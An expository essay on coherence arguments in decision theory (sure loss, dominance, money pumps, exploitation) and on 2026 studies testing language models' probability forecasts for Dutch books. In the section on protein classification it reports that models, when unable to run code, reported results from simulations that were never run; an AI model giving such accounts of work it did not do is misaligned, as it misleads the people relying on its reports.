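# Sure loss, strict dominance and exploitation by an adversary: what incoherence costs, and which cost AI risk arguments need

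## Four costs that incoherence is said to carry

Coherence arguments are arguments that an agent whose beliefs or preferences break certain formal rules will be worse off for breaking them. They belong to decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act. Usually the agent is a person, but writers on AI safety also use these arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

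The arguments about beliefs came first. In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey remarked, almost in passing, that a clever bettor could make a book against anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, that is, arrange bets on which that person would lose however things turned out. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) traces the first example about preferences to 1955, and the name "money pump" to 1965. The later literature describes at least four costs of incoherence: suffering a sure loss, choosing something that another option beats, trading down to a worse version of what one already had, and enriching an opponent.

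### States, options and expected utility

A walker has two options, taking an umbrella or leaving it. The states are rain and no rain, the features of the world that she does not control and that affect how her choice turns out. Her credence in rain is how strongly she believes it will rain, given as a number from 0 to 1. Her preferences rank the possible outcomes. She likes being dry with her hands free best, being dry and carrying an umbrella second, and being wet least. A utility is a number that records how strongly she prefers an outcome.

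An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Her utilities are 10 for staying dry without the umbrella, 5 for staying dry with it and 0 for getting wet. Taking the umbrella gives 5 whether or not it rains, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. According to expected utility theory, she should take the umbrella.

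Replacing the utilities 10, 5 and 0 with 8, 4 and 2 keeps the ranking of outcomes the same but reverses the recommendation, because leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4. The gaps between utilities must therefore mean something, and the usual way to give them a meaning, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is to ask about lotteries. With the first set of utilities, carrying an umbrella is halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the walker is indifferent between carrying it and a fifty-fifty gamble on being wet or being dry and free. With the second set, it is a third of the way up, so she is indifferent between carrying it and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of the best outcome. Leaving the umbrella at home gives her a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so she prefers to take it with the first set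 of utilities and leave it with the second.

### Rules for credences and rules for preferences

An agent is coherent if it conforms to a stated set of rules. Two such sets are relevant here, and an agent can satisfy one while breaking the other.

The rules for credences are the probability axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives as three:

- No credence is below 0. This excludes a credence of −0.1 in rain.
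- A tautology has credence 1. "It will rain or it will not" is an example.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the two credences. Someone who gives 1/6 to a die landing on one and 1/6 to its landing on two must give 1/3 to "one or two".

The rules for preferences between options, including lotteries, are the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published their theory in 1944.

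Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Gustafsson's example of a violation is a person who cannot compare an apple with an orange. She prefers neither, but she is not indifferent either. If she were, a one-cent charge for the apple would make her take the orange. The apple with the charge is a souring of the apple, a version worse in one respect she cares about and otherwise the same. If the charge need not lead her to choose the orange, she has a preferential gap. Some economists identify preference with choice behaviour, and on that view Completeness holds automatically, since she must end up taking one fruit or the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat preference as a judgement that explains choice, which makes Completeness a substantive requirement.

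Preferences are transitive if an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and prefers less sugar when she cannot taste the difference. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, which violates transitivity.

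Under the independence axiom, a preference between two options stays the same when the same chance of some further option is mixed into both. A person might prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, and also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. But the second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of winning nothing mixed into each option, so holding both preferences violates the axiom. Many people have such preferences.

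Continuity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other lottery between them is worse. Gustafsson's example of a violation is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death, however small, to get the second bar. Many people think they feel this way about small rewards, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing a street carries a small chance of being killed.

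Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some assignment of utilities represents the agent as maximising expected utility. This result, a representation theorem, involves no bets, trades or losses, so showing that breaking an axiom has a cost requires a further argument, which may appeal to any of four costs.

### The four costs

A bettor faces a sure loss when the bets she has accepted have a negative total payoff in every possible state. Suppose she has credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. She pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $1.20 and gets $1 back. The pair is a Dutch book because she found each ticket acceptable on its own, but together they guarantee a loss. By the Dutch book theorem, some such set of bets exists for any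 betting prices that violate the probability axioms.

A dominated choice need not involve a loss. Option X strictly dominates option Y if X gives a better result in every state. Suppose X and Y are free tickets. X pays $10 if it rains and $6 if it stays dry, while Y pays $8 and $5. Someone who takes Y gains money whatever the weather, but would have gained more with X. If Y also paid $6 in dry weather, X would dominate it only weakly, meaning that X is worse in no state and better in at least one. A plan, or sequence of choices, is dominated in a similar sense if its result is worse, by the person's own preferences, than that of another sequence they could have followed. For example, a man who dislikes walking follows a dominated plan if he goes to the baker, comes home, and then sets out again for the post office next door to the baker.

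A money pump is a sequence of trade offers that leads an agent to end up with a worse version of something it could have kept by refusing every offer. In the 1955 example, as Gustafsson retells it, a candidate holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers each new contract he is offered to the one he holds, so he pays the dean $20 to swap the full professorship for an assistant professorship at $6,000, another $20 to swap that for an associate professorship at $5,500, and a final $20 to get the full professorship back. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less.

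Adversarial exploitation occurs when another party profits, at the agent's expense, from trades that the other party chose and the agent accepted. The dean exploits the candidate in this way. If each $20 had been destroyed instead of going to the dean, the candidate would have been just as badly off, but nobody would have exploited him.

### Five questions that tell them apart

Each kind of loss is measured against a different baseline. In a sure loss, the baseline is zero, the position of someone who placed no bets. In a dominated choice, it is another option, so the holder of ticket Y can be up $5 and still have chosen wrongly. In a money pump, it is what the agent could have kept by walking away. Falling short of some of these baselines is stronger evidence of a fault than falling short of others. If a person can receive any finite sum she names, she could always have named a larger one,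 however orderly her preferences are. Gustafsson concludes from infinite cases like this one that forgoing a sure benefit is not in itself a sign of irrationality. He bases his arguments on the narrower fault of knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free.

It also matters whether the loss comes in every state. If it does not, it may just be bad luck, like that of a walker who leaves her umbrella at home on a day with a 5% chance of rain and gets soaked. Sure losses and strictly dominated options meet this condition by definition. So does a money pump, because a souring is certain to be worse in some respect. A weakly dominated choice may turn out no worse than the option that dominates it. For Continuity, Gustafsson finds only what he calls "almost a money-pump argument", in which the exploiter collects a fixed sum but runs an arbitrarily small risk of having to hand over something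 the agent values more. An exploiter can profit at much worse odds than that, as a casino does even though some of its customers go home ahead.

The number of choices required also varies. One is enough for choosing a dominated option, and one can be enough for a sure loss. For example, someone who pays $1.10 for a ticket worth $1 whether or not it rains is certain to lose 10 cents. A money pump requires a sequence of offers. Two of the standard objections to money-pump arguments are that the agent could look ahead and refuse the early trades, or could make a plan and stick to it. Neither objection helps someone who has already chosen a dominated option.

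The costs also differ in who else must be present. A dominated option requires no one else. A sure loss requires someone to take the correct side of the bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the loss is sure only in the sense that it follows if the bettor places the bets and they settle. She can decline to bet, and a bookmaker who bought the two rain tickets from her at 60 cents each, instead of selling them to her, would give her a sure gain of 20 cents. A money pump requires a source of offers, which need not gain anything. Only adversarial exploitation requires a party that picks the trades and keeps the proceeds. It therefore helps to distinguish "exploitable" from "exploited". An agent is exploitable if some possible sequence of offers would produce the loss, whether or not anyone ever makes them. Gustafsson claims only that agents with cyclic preferences are exploitable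 in this sense. He does not assume that anyone is likely to meet a money pump, because he aims to show that such preferences are irrational, which is a separate matter from whether they have bad effects.

The last question is what the agent knows in advance. A dealer who knows that a painting is a forgery can exploit a buyer with faultless credences and preferences, and her loss reflects only her ignorance. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole set-up before the first offer. Dutch books fit this requirement less easily. Someone who has never seen a proof of a complicated logical truth may reasonably give it credence 0.5, and would then accept 50 cents for a promise to pay $1 if it is true. She is bound to lose 50 cents, though perhaps neither she nor the bookmaker can foresee it.

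| Cost | Loss against what? | In every state? | How many choices? | Another party? | What the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure loss | Zero (no bets) | Yes | One or more bets | Someone to take the other side | May be unable to foresee the loss |
| Dominated option or plan | Another option or plan | Yes for a strictly dominated option; not always for a weakly dominated option or a plan | One for an option, several for a plan | None | Must know the alternatives for the choice to count as a mistake |
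| Money pump | What refusing every offer would have kept | Yes | A sequence of offers | A source of offers, which need not gain | Must know the whole sequence for the loss to count against its preferences |
| Adversarial exploitation | The agent's position without the trades | Not always; a profit on average is enough | One or more trades | One that chooses the trades and gains | Often less than the other party |

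### One word for all four

Writers in this field often don't distinguish between the terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the money-pump argument for Transitivity with a paragraph that refers to "sure losses", to choosing "a dominated option" and to serving as a money pump. Gustafsson classes Dutch-book arguments as money-pump arguments about credences.

In a 2023 post criticising coherence arguments about advanced AI, the philosopher Elliott Thornley lists the usual terms, including "dominated strategies", "exploitation", "money-pumping" and "Dutch Books", and writes that in this context each means "roughly the same thing". He defines one strategy as dominated by another if it is worse in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. He reserves "exploited", "money-pumped" and "Dutch-booked" for cases in which the agent's loss is someone else's gain. He groups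 the terms together to save words, and this does little harm to his argument. He claims that no theorem shows that every agent who fails to maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. On his definitions, every exploited agent has followed a dominated strategy, so if he is right, no theorem shows that all such agents are liable to exploitation either.

The shorthand causes trouble when a reader has to reason the other way, from a cost someone has established to one someone has merely asserted. Even the word "dominated" can change meaning. Suppose a candidate prefers the full professorship at $5,000 to the associate post at $5,500, but takes the associate post. He has chosen an option that is worse by his own preferences whatever the state of the world, so it is strictly dominated in the sense used above. But because it pays $500 more, it is better in one respect, and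 so it is not dominated in Thornley's sense.

A larger mistake is to treat an argument against incoherent credences as an argument against incoherent preferences. The two rain tickets are evidence against a set of credences, but they have no bearing on the coffee drinker, whose credences can be coherent even though her preferences are cyclic. The Dutch book theorem therefore doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to accept Completeness or Independence. Similarly, a proof that an agent will sometimes choose ticket Y over ticket X doesn't show that the agent will be ruined. Predicting that rivals will drain its resources also requires assuming that someone can find the trades it would wrongly accept, has a reason to offer them, and can keep offering them before the agent changes its behavior.

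## Testing stated probabilities for a sure loss

The bettor who gave credence 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain was easy to identify as incoherent because her credences added up to more than 1. Someone with fourteen credences about overlapping events can violate the probability axioms even if no two of the credences look inconsistent. We can test a larger set by treating each credence as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, then calculating the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by buying or selling any combination of tickets at those prices.

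### Finding the bookmaker's best bets

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) sets up this search as a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. The tester first lists the events and the states, which are the most specific possibilities the events distinguish. The events "rain" and "wind" give four states: both, neither, rain alone and wind alone. The number of states can grow fast. Four ranges for a stock's daily return give four states for one day and 256 for four days. With enough events, a bookmaker may lack the computing power to find a Dutch book even when one exists.

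Let pᵢ be the credence in event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in state j and 0 if it does not. The bookmaker stakes an amount bᵢ on event i, with a negative amount meaning a bet against it. The stake costs bᵢpᵢ and returns bᵢ if the event happens, so the bookmaker's net gain in state j is bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). Adding these gains up over all the events gives the bookmaker's total in each state, and the lowest of the totals is what the bookmaker is sure to make. The linear program looks for the stakes that make this lowest total as high as possible:

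> guaranteed profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Without the limit on total stakes, the bookmaker could double any sure profit by doubling every bet.

In the rain example, the bookmaker's best plan is to bet half a unit against each event. The bookmaker sells the bettor a 50-cent ticket on rain for 30 cents and a 50-cent ticket on no rain for 30 cents, then pays 50 cents on the winning ticket. The bookmaker makes 10 cents whatever the weather, or 0.1 per unit staked.

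The same number comes out of a second calculation, which involves no bets. Let π be a probability distribution over the states, and let (Mπ)ᵢ be the probability it gives to event i. Then

> guaranteed profit = min over π of maxᵢ |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|

This is the distance from the stated credences to the nearest coherent ones, where "distance" means the largest change to any single credence. The bettor's nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, each 0.1 away from what she stated. No coherent pair is closer, because her credences add up to 1.2 and must fall by 0.2 in total, so at least one must fall by 0.1 or more.

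To see why the two calculations agree, suppose the bookmaker bets first and an opponent then picks a probability distribution over the states instead of a single state. This gives the opponent no extra power, because some single state is always at least as bad for the bookmaker as any distribution. By the minimax theorem, the bookmaker can guarantee the same profit if the opponent commits to a distribution first and the bookmaker replies. The best reply is to put the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability, which earns exactly that gap. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible, which is the nearest coherent forecast.

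Andrews and Sarkar illustrate the program with a language model's answers about a stock's next-day return. With z as the return divided by its recent standard deviation, the model gave probability 0.4000 to z lying between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to between −1 and 1. The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but their sum is 0.7833. The bookmaker buys a third of a unit on each of the narrow ranges and sells a third of a unit on the wide one. The payouts cancel in every state, and the bookmaker keeps a third of the 0.0334 difference, or 0.01113. The distance calculation also gives 0.01113. Raising the two small probabilities by that amount and lowering the large one by the same amount makes the three coherent.

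### De Finetti's theorem and its converse

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that credences in a finite set of events are open to a Dutch book, a combination of bets at those prices that guarantees a loss, exactly when no probability distribution over the states yields them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits proofs of the converse direction, that credences fitting a distribution allow no Dutch book, to R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny, who worked independently and both published in 1955. De Finetti later gave a second criterion, which scores credences against outcomes instead of betting on them.

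Profit and distance are equal, so one is zero exactly when the other is, which proves both halves. The converse can also be proved directly. If a single distribution sets all the prices, each bet has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of them. No combination can therefore lose money in every state, because its average profit would then be negative.

Without the converse, the theorem would be a poor reason to obey the probability axioms, because a person who obeyed them might be just as exposed to a sure loss as one who did not. But the converse holds only for a suitable list of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of "nothing is both red and green all over", which is a necessary truth but not a tautology. A person with credence 0.9 in it breaks no axiom if the axioms demand full credence only in tautologies. Yet a bookmaker who knows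 that the opposite is impossible can pay her 90 cents for a bet that is certain to return $1. A tester who leaves a possible state off the list will make the reverse mistake and find Dutch books that don't exist. Andrews and Sarkar avoid both problems by building their events from numerical ranges, whose logical relations they know from the start.

Passing the test is no evidence of accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow has coherent credences. The result also depends on which events the tester asks about. Adding events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so a score of zero on a short list may become positive on a longer one.

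### Agents who don't trade at their credences

De Finetti's theorem is about prices. To apply it to a person's credences, we have to assume that she will both buy and sell a ticket at a price equal to her credence, and that she judges each bet on its own. Each of these assumptions can be challenged.

People often have one price for buying a bet and another for selling it. One reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from Darrell Rowbottom, is that a seller gets cash now and may have to pay later, while a buyer pays now and waits. Another is that a person may not know enough to name one number. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of probability on this basis, in which the lowest price at which a person will sell is separate from, and usually higher than, the highest price at which she will buy.

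Suppose a cautious bettor will pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and will sell one for 60 cents or more. She has the same two prices for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets takes in 80 cents and pays out $1. A bookmaker who buys both from her pays $1.20 and gets $1 back. No combination of these bets gives a bookmaker a sure profit, although no single probability function describes her prices. In general, such a person avoids a sure loss exactly when at least one probability distribution gives every event a probability between her buying and selling prices, inclusive. Here, any probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6 works. She will neither buy nor sell at 50 cents, and she still won't at 49, much like the person with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange.

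An agent with separate buying and selling prices can still face a sure loss if her buying prices are too high, as they are for someone who pays 60 cents for each ticket. The linear program also works for such agents, as long as the bookmaker sells at the agent's buying price and buys at her selling price.

The philosopher Brian Hedden raised a different objection in 2013. He argued that even if an incoherent agent has one price for buying and selling a bet, that price need not equal her credence. Suppose the bettor with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 decides by expected utility and cares only about money. Buying a $1 ticket on rain at price n has an expected value of 0.6 × (1 − n) − 0.6 × n, which is positive when n is below 0.5 and negative when it is above, so she prices the ticket at 50 cents. In general, on Hedden's account, the price of a $1 ticket is the credence in the event divided by the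 sum of the credences in the event and its opposite, here 0.6 / 1.2. She prices the ticket against rain at 50 cents too, so she pays $1 for the two tickets and gets $1 back. No book on rain will work against her, because she accepts only the bets that a person with coherent credences of 0.5 would accept.

The step from incoherent credences to a sure loss assumes that credences in an event and its opposite add up to 1, which is part of what a Dutch book argument is meant to prove.

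Pettigrew (2018) replies in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* that intuition supports each pricing rule in some cases. If credences were prices, someone with credence 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation would pay up to £99 for a ticket that pays £100 if the proposition is true. Hedden's rule sets the limit at £50, which seems more sensible. But suppose Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it will stay dry, while Dima has credence 0.01 that it will rain and Esther has 0.99. Hedden's rule makes both of them pay up to £100 for a ticket that pays £100 if it rains. Dima could surely refuse to pay £99 on the grounds that she thinks rain very unlikely.

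Pettigrew's more damaging point is that escaping a Dutch book does not mean escaping every bad choice. One of Hedden's examples is an agent whose credences are incoherent in such a way that no set of bets she would accept guarantees a loss. Call the three states rain, snow and dry. She gives 0.7 to rain, 0.8 to rain or snow, and 0 both to dry and to snow or dry. Now she must choose between two options:

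| | Rain | Snow | Dry | Expected utility by her credences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

A bettor who has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain can prefer an option that is worse in every state. Assuming she gives credence 1 to a tautology, she values a certain $55 at $55. She values a ticket that pays $50 if it rains and $49 if it doesn't at 0.6 × 50 + 0.6 × 49, or $59.40. She would therefore turn down the $55 for the ticket, even though the ticket pays less whether or not it rains.

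Pettigrew proves that an agent who maximises expected utility always ranks a dominating option above the one it dominates if and only if her credences are a probability function multiplied by a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. Credences of 0.45 in rain, 0.45 in no rain and 0.9 in a tautology would pass, since they are 0.5, 0.5 and 1 multiplied by 0.9. To rule these out, he argues that when someone gives an event's opposite a credence of 0, as this agent does with a contradiction, her credence in the event should set her price after all. She would then sell a $1 ticket on the tautology for 90 cents and be certain to lose 10 cents. Hedden's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that all incoherent credences lead to a sure loss, but most of the agents it shows can avoid that loss still choose dominated options.

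The remaining assumption is that the agent judges bets one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. She might risk $2 on either of two bets for the chance of winning enough to buy a newspaper, but refuse to take both because she could lose all her money and have to walk home. Measuring the stakes in utility instead of dollars solves this problem only if the utility of the two bets together equals the sum of their separate utilities. A more basic difficulty is that a person who sees all the bets together can calculate the total. Few people would pay $1.20 for two tickets if they noticed that the pair was worth exactly $1.

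### A book against a plan for changing credences

Someone whose credences are coherent at each time can still be open to a sure loss if she plans to revise them in the wrong way. The usual rule for revising credences is conditionalization. After she learns E and nothing more, her new credence in A should equal her old credence in A given E, which is her old credence in "A and E" divided by her old credence in E. David Lewis devised a set of bets that guarantees a loss for people who plan to break this rule, and Paul Teller published it in 1973.

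Suppose a walker thinks there is a 50% chance that her barometer will fall tonight, and an 80% chance of rain if it does. By conditionalization, she should raise her credence in rain to 0.8 if the barometer falls, but she plans to raise it only to 0.6. A bookmaker who knows this offers her the following trades, each fair by her credences at the time.

| Trade | Price | The ticket pays |
|---|---|---|
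| Tonight she buys a ticket on "the barometer falls and it rains" | 40 cents | $1 |
| Tonight she buys a ticket on "the barometer does not fall" | 40 cents | 80 cents |
| Tonight she buys a ticket on "the barometer falls" | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| If the barometer falls, she then sells a ticket on rain | 60 cents | $1 |

She spends 90 cents tonight. If the barometer doesn't fall, she collects 80 cents and has lost 10. If it does fall, she collects 20 cents and sells the rain ticket for 60 cents. The first ticket pays her whatever she then owes on the rain ticket, so she has again lost 10 cents.

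To construct this book, the bookmaker needs to know more than was needed for the simple rain tickets, because the bets depend on knowing tonight what the walker will do if the barometer falls. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, Bas van Fraassen pointed out that nobody can construct the bets against a person who has no settled plan and simply ends up with a credence of 0.6. The sure loss is therefore an objection only to adopting a deviant plan in advance.

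The possible pieces of evidence must also exclude one another. J. Dmitri Gallow showed that if they overlap, even a person who conditionalizes can face a sure loss. Suppose a card is known to be red or a king, and a friend will truthfully say either "it's red" or "it's a king". Two of the 28 possible cards are red kings, so the person's credence in a red king starts at 1/14. Conditionalizing raises it to 1/13 if the friend says "red" and to 1/2 if the friend says "king". The bookmaker can therefore buy a ticket on a red king from the person beforehand and be certain to sell it back at a higher price.

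Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how much a bettor can win with such a book. They call a predictive model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of its possible predictions after the next update, weighted by the model's own probabilities. This condition concerns how predictions change, so a model can fail it even if its probabilities obey the axioms at every moment.

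Suppose the walker would correctly lower her credence in rain to 0.2 if the barometer did not fall. Her credence now is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, but the average of her planned credences is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The bookmaker sells her a $1 rain ticket for 50 cents. The bookmaker also pays her 40 cents for a promise to pay, after she reads the barometer, whatever price she then puts on a rain ticket. After the reading, the bookmaker buys back the ticket at that price. This payment cancels what she owes on the promise, so she loses 10 cents.

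How large can the bets be? Reason and colleagues require that the agent's wealth always cover the largest sum she could owe on the contracts she has sold. If the walker starts with $1 and the ticket pays α dollars, she has 1 − 0.1α left after the first trades and might owe α. The largest permissible ticket therefore pays about 91 cents, and she loses 9.1% of her wealth. The general formula for the share is

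> TV / (1 + TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the current prediction and the expected future prediction give to any one event. For the walker it is 0.1. Reason and colleagues prove that no book under these rules can take more. Since TV is never above 1, one update can never cost an agent more than half its wealth this way, though nothing in the proof prevents a bookmaker from coming back after the next update.

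An agent can fail this test even if her current credences contain no mistake. In an example by William Talbott, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person is 99% sure that she ate spaghetti last night. She eats it about one night in ten, and she expects that in a year she will have forgotten the meal and will give it a probability of 0.1. The distance between the two probabilities is 0.89, so by the formula a bookmaker could take about 47% of her wealth. She would still be wrong to lower her credence today to prevent this loss.

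This kind of incoherence can also affect decisions without causing a sure loss. Reason and colleagues studied models that choose which data to collect next. Several standard formulas for how much a model expects to learn from new data give identical answers for a coherent model, so researchers use them interchangeably. For every approximate model in the study, the formulas led to different choices of data in a substantial share of decisions. How much this harmed the results depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were, and only secondarily on how incoherent it was.

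### Tests on language models

Andrews and Sarkar applied their linear program to 15 language models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They used 100 stock-days (pairs of a stock and a date) from the second half of 2025. For each, they gave the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, usually without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. Four ranges of return combine to form 14 events, not counting the impossible event and the certain one. In the basic experiment, they asked each question in a fresh session, so the model could not see its other answers. Across all variations, they collected 365,100 answers.

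GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.002067 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with a mean of 0.1994. Making the answers coherent meant moving some of them by an average of about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 points for Mistral. Rounding explains almost none of this incoherence, because the models had to answer to four decimal places and rounding at that level can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

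Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better, and it ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.9143. This is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because several of the models had training data from after the dates in question, and a model that had memorised the returns would do well on both measures. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the sample begins, so memorisation cannot explain its score.

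The "profit" measures how incoherent the answers were. Nobody traded on these forecasts, so no one lost money.

The further experiments, all on GPT-OSS-120B, show that the result depends on how the questions are presented. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit fell almost to the level of rounding error. Most of the seven irrelevant notes they tried significantly increased incoherence, including one saying that the user had drunk coffee that morning and one giving a phone's battery level as 70%. The worst note raised incoherence about tenfold. In one of the most harmful, the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of about 70%. Such a hint may push the answers to a question and to its opposite in the same direction. Random variation was not the main cause of the incoherence, since 95% of the answers were identical across five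 repetitions.

Questions that connected several events also increased incoherence. Asking about two stocks jointly, as well as about each separately, raised the mean profit by 0.00244, which is more than the original figure. Part of that rise could come from having more events on the list, so another comparison used sets of equal size. The sets with tighter logical links still produced higher mean profits, by 0.00097 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. These results cover only one model and one subject, so they are weak evidence of how the other 14 would respond to the same changes.

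Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast between separate and joint questions on quite different topics. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B on forecasting questions about politics, economics, technology and society. Ten scenarios tested whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes added up to 1. Ten tested whether a model ever rated an event less likely than a narrower event it contained, such as a film scoring at least 90% with critics being rated less likely than it scoring at least 95%. The last ten tested whether two descriptions of the same event received the same probability.

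When the researchers asked the questions in separate chats, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Within a single dialogue, the rate fell for all three models, to 10% for Gemini and one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply elementary probability rules but do not keep a common set of beliefs across conversations.

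This is another form of the assumption about judging bets one at a time. A model that answers each question in a separate session is like a bettor who never sees the whole package of bets. If it answers all the questions together, it can check that its probabilities add up. Whether the separate-session results matter depends on who would hold the bets. If two strangers each ask a chatbot one question and bet on the answer, neither faces a sure loss. A company that let a model set prices in separate sessions, and honoured all of them, would hold all the bets and could face one.

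Filbry and colleagues also tested how models revise their probabilities, but measured the distance from the correct answer instead of constructing bets. In an invented protein-classification task, they gave each model the starting probabilities, the distribution of hidden attributes within each class of protein, a description of how experimental results depend on those attributes, and the results so far. The model had to calculate how likely those results were under each class. Models answering without step-by-step reasoning soon drifted far from the probabilities that conditionalization requires. With reasoning, recent open-weight models came close to the exact answer. A harder version of the task had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the method it needed but could not run one, and the models' errors on this version included reporting results from simulations that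 were never run. Once it could run Python code, Gemini wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

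## Testing a choice for strict dominance

A tester can check a choice for strict dominance without a bookmaker, by comparing it with the other options the agent had.

### Comparing payoffs state by state

The tester lists what each option pays in each state and checks whether another option pays more than the chosen one in every state. A free ticket that pays $4 if it rains and $2 if it stays dry strictly dominates a free ticket that pays $3 if it rains and $1 if it stays dry. Someone who took the worse ticket every day would still get richer, so a dominated choice need not be a sure loss. But a sure loss always involves a dominated choice if the person was free to refuse the bets, because refusing would have left her better off in every state.

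Comparing options in pairs can miss a dominated one. Suppose the tickets pay (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Neither (3, 0) nor (0, 3) beats (1, 1) in both states. But if the walker tosses a fair coin to choose between the first two, her average payoff is 1.5 whether it rains or stays dry, so the even mixture strictly dominates (1, 1).

If the payoffs are in dollars, she could dispute this, because the coin may leave her with nothing and a cautious person might reasonably prefer a certain $1. The numbers in the table must therefore be utilities, which already reflect her attitude to risk. If her utility is the square root of the sum she wins, for example, the payoffs become (1.73, 0), (0, 1.73) and (1, 1). The even mixture now averages only 0.87 in each state, so the certain dollar is no longer dominated. *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio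 and colleagues, 2016) gives a more general result: greater risk aversion expands the set of actions that are best under some belief.

When the numbers are utilities, the walker doesn't need the coin to do better than (1, 1). If her credence in rain is p, the expected utility of (3, 0) is 3p and that of (0, 3) is 3(1 − p). At least one of these is 1.5 or more, whatever p is, so one of the two tickets always has higher expected utility than (1, 1), which has 1.

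For larger tables, a linear program like the bookmaker's can find the best mixture. Let x be the option under test, and let u(m, s) be the average utility of mixture m in state s. Then

> margin = max over m of min over s of [u(m, s) − u(x, s)]

The margin is never negative, because a mixture may consist of x alone. If it is positive, some mixture strictly dominates x. The margin for (1, 1) in the original table is 0.5.

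The columns of the table must be states that the choice does not affect. "Stolen" and "not stolen" don't qualify when a cyclist is deciding whether to lock her bicycle, because locking it makes theft less likely. If she used them as columns, not locking would look better in both, because it saves her the effort.

### Which credences could justify the choice?

Two results connect dominance with probability. Both hold when there are finitely many options and states, and "best" in each allows for ties:

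- Some mixture strictly dominates an option exactly when no probabilities for the states make that option best.
- An option escapes weak dominance exactly when some probabilities, all of them above zero, make it best.

Writers usually credit these results to the game theorist David Pearce, as *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) does. Pearce published them in 1984 for two-player games, where the opponent's move takes the place of the state. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, remarks that others had discovered the first result before Pearce, who himself cited earlier versions from statistics.

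Five options from Battigalli's lecture illustrate both results:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | When is it best? | What dominates it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 1 | When state 2 has probability ½ or less | Nothing |
| b | 1 | 4 | When state 2 has probability ½ or more | Nothing |
| c | 2 | 2 | Never | An even mixture of a and b, strictly (2.5 in each state) |
| e | 4 | 0 | Only when state 2 has probability 0 | Option a, weakly |
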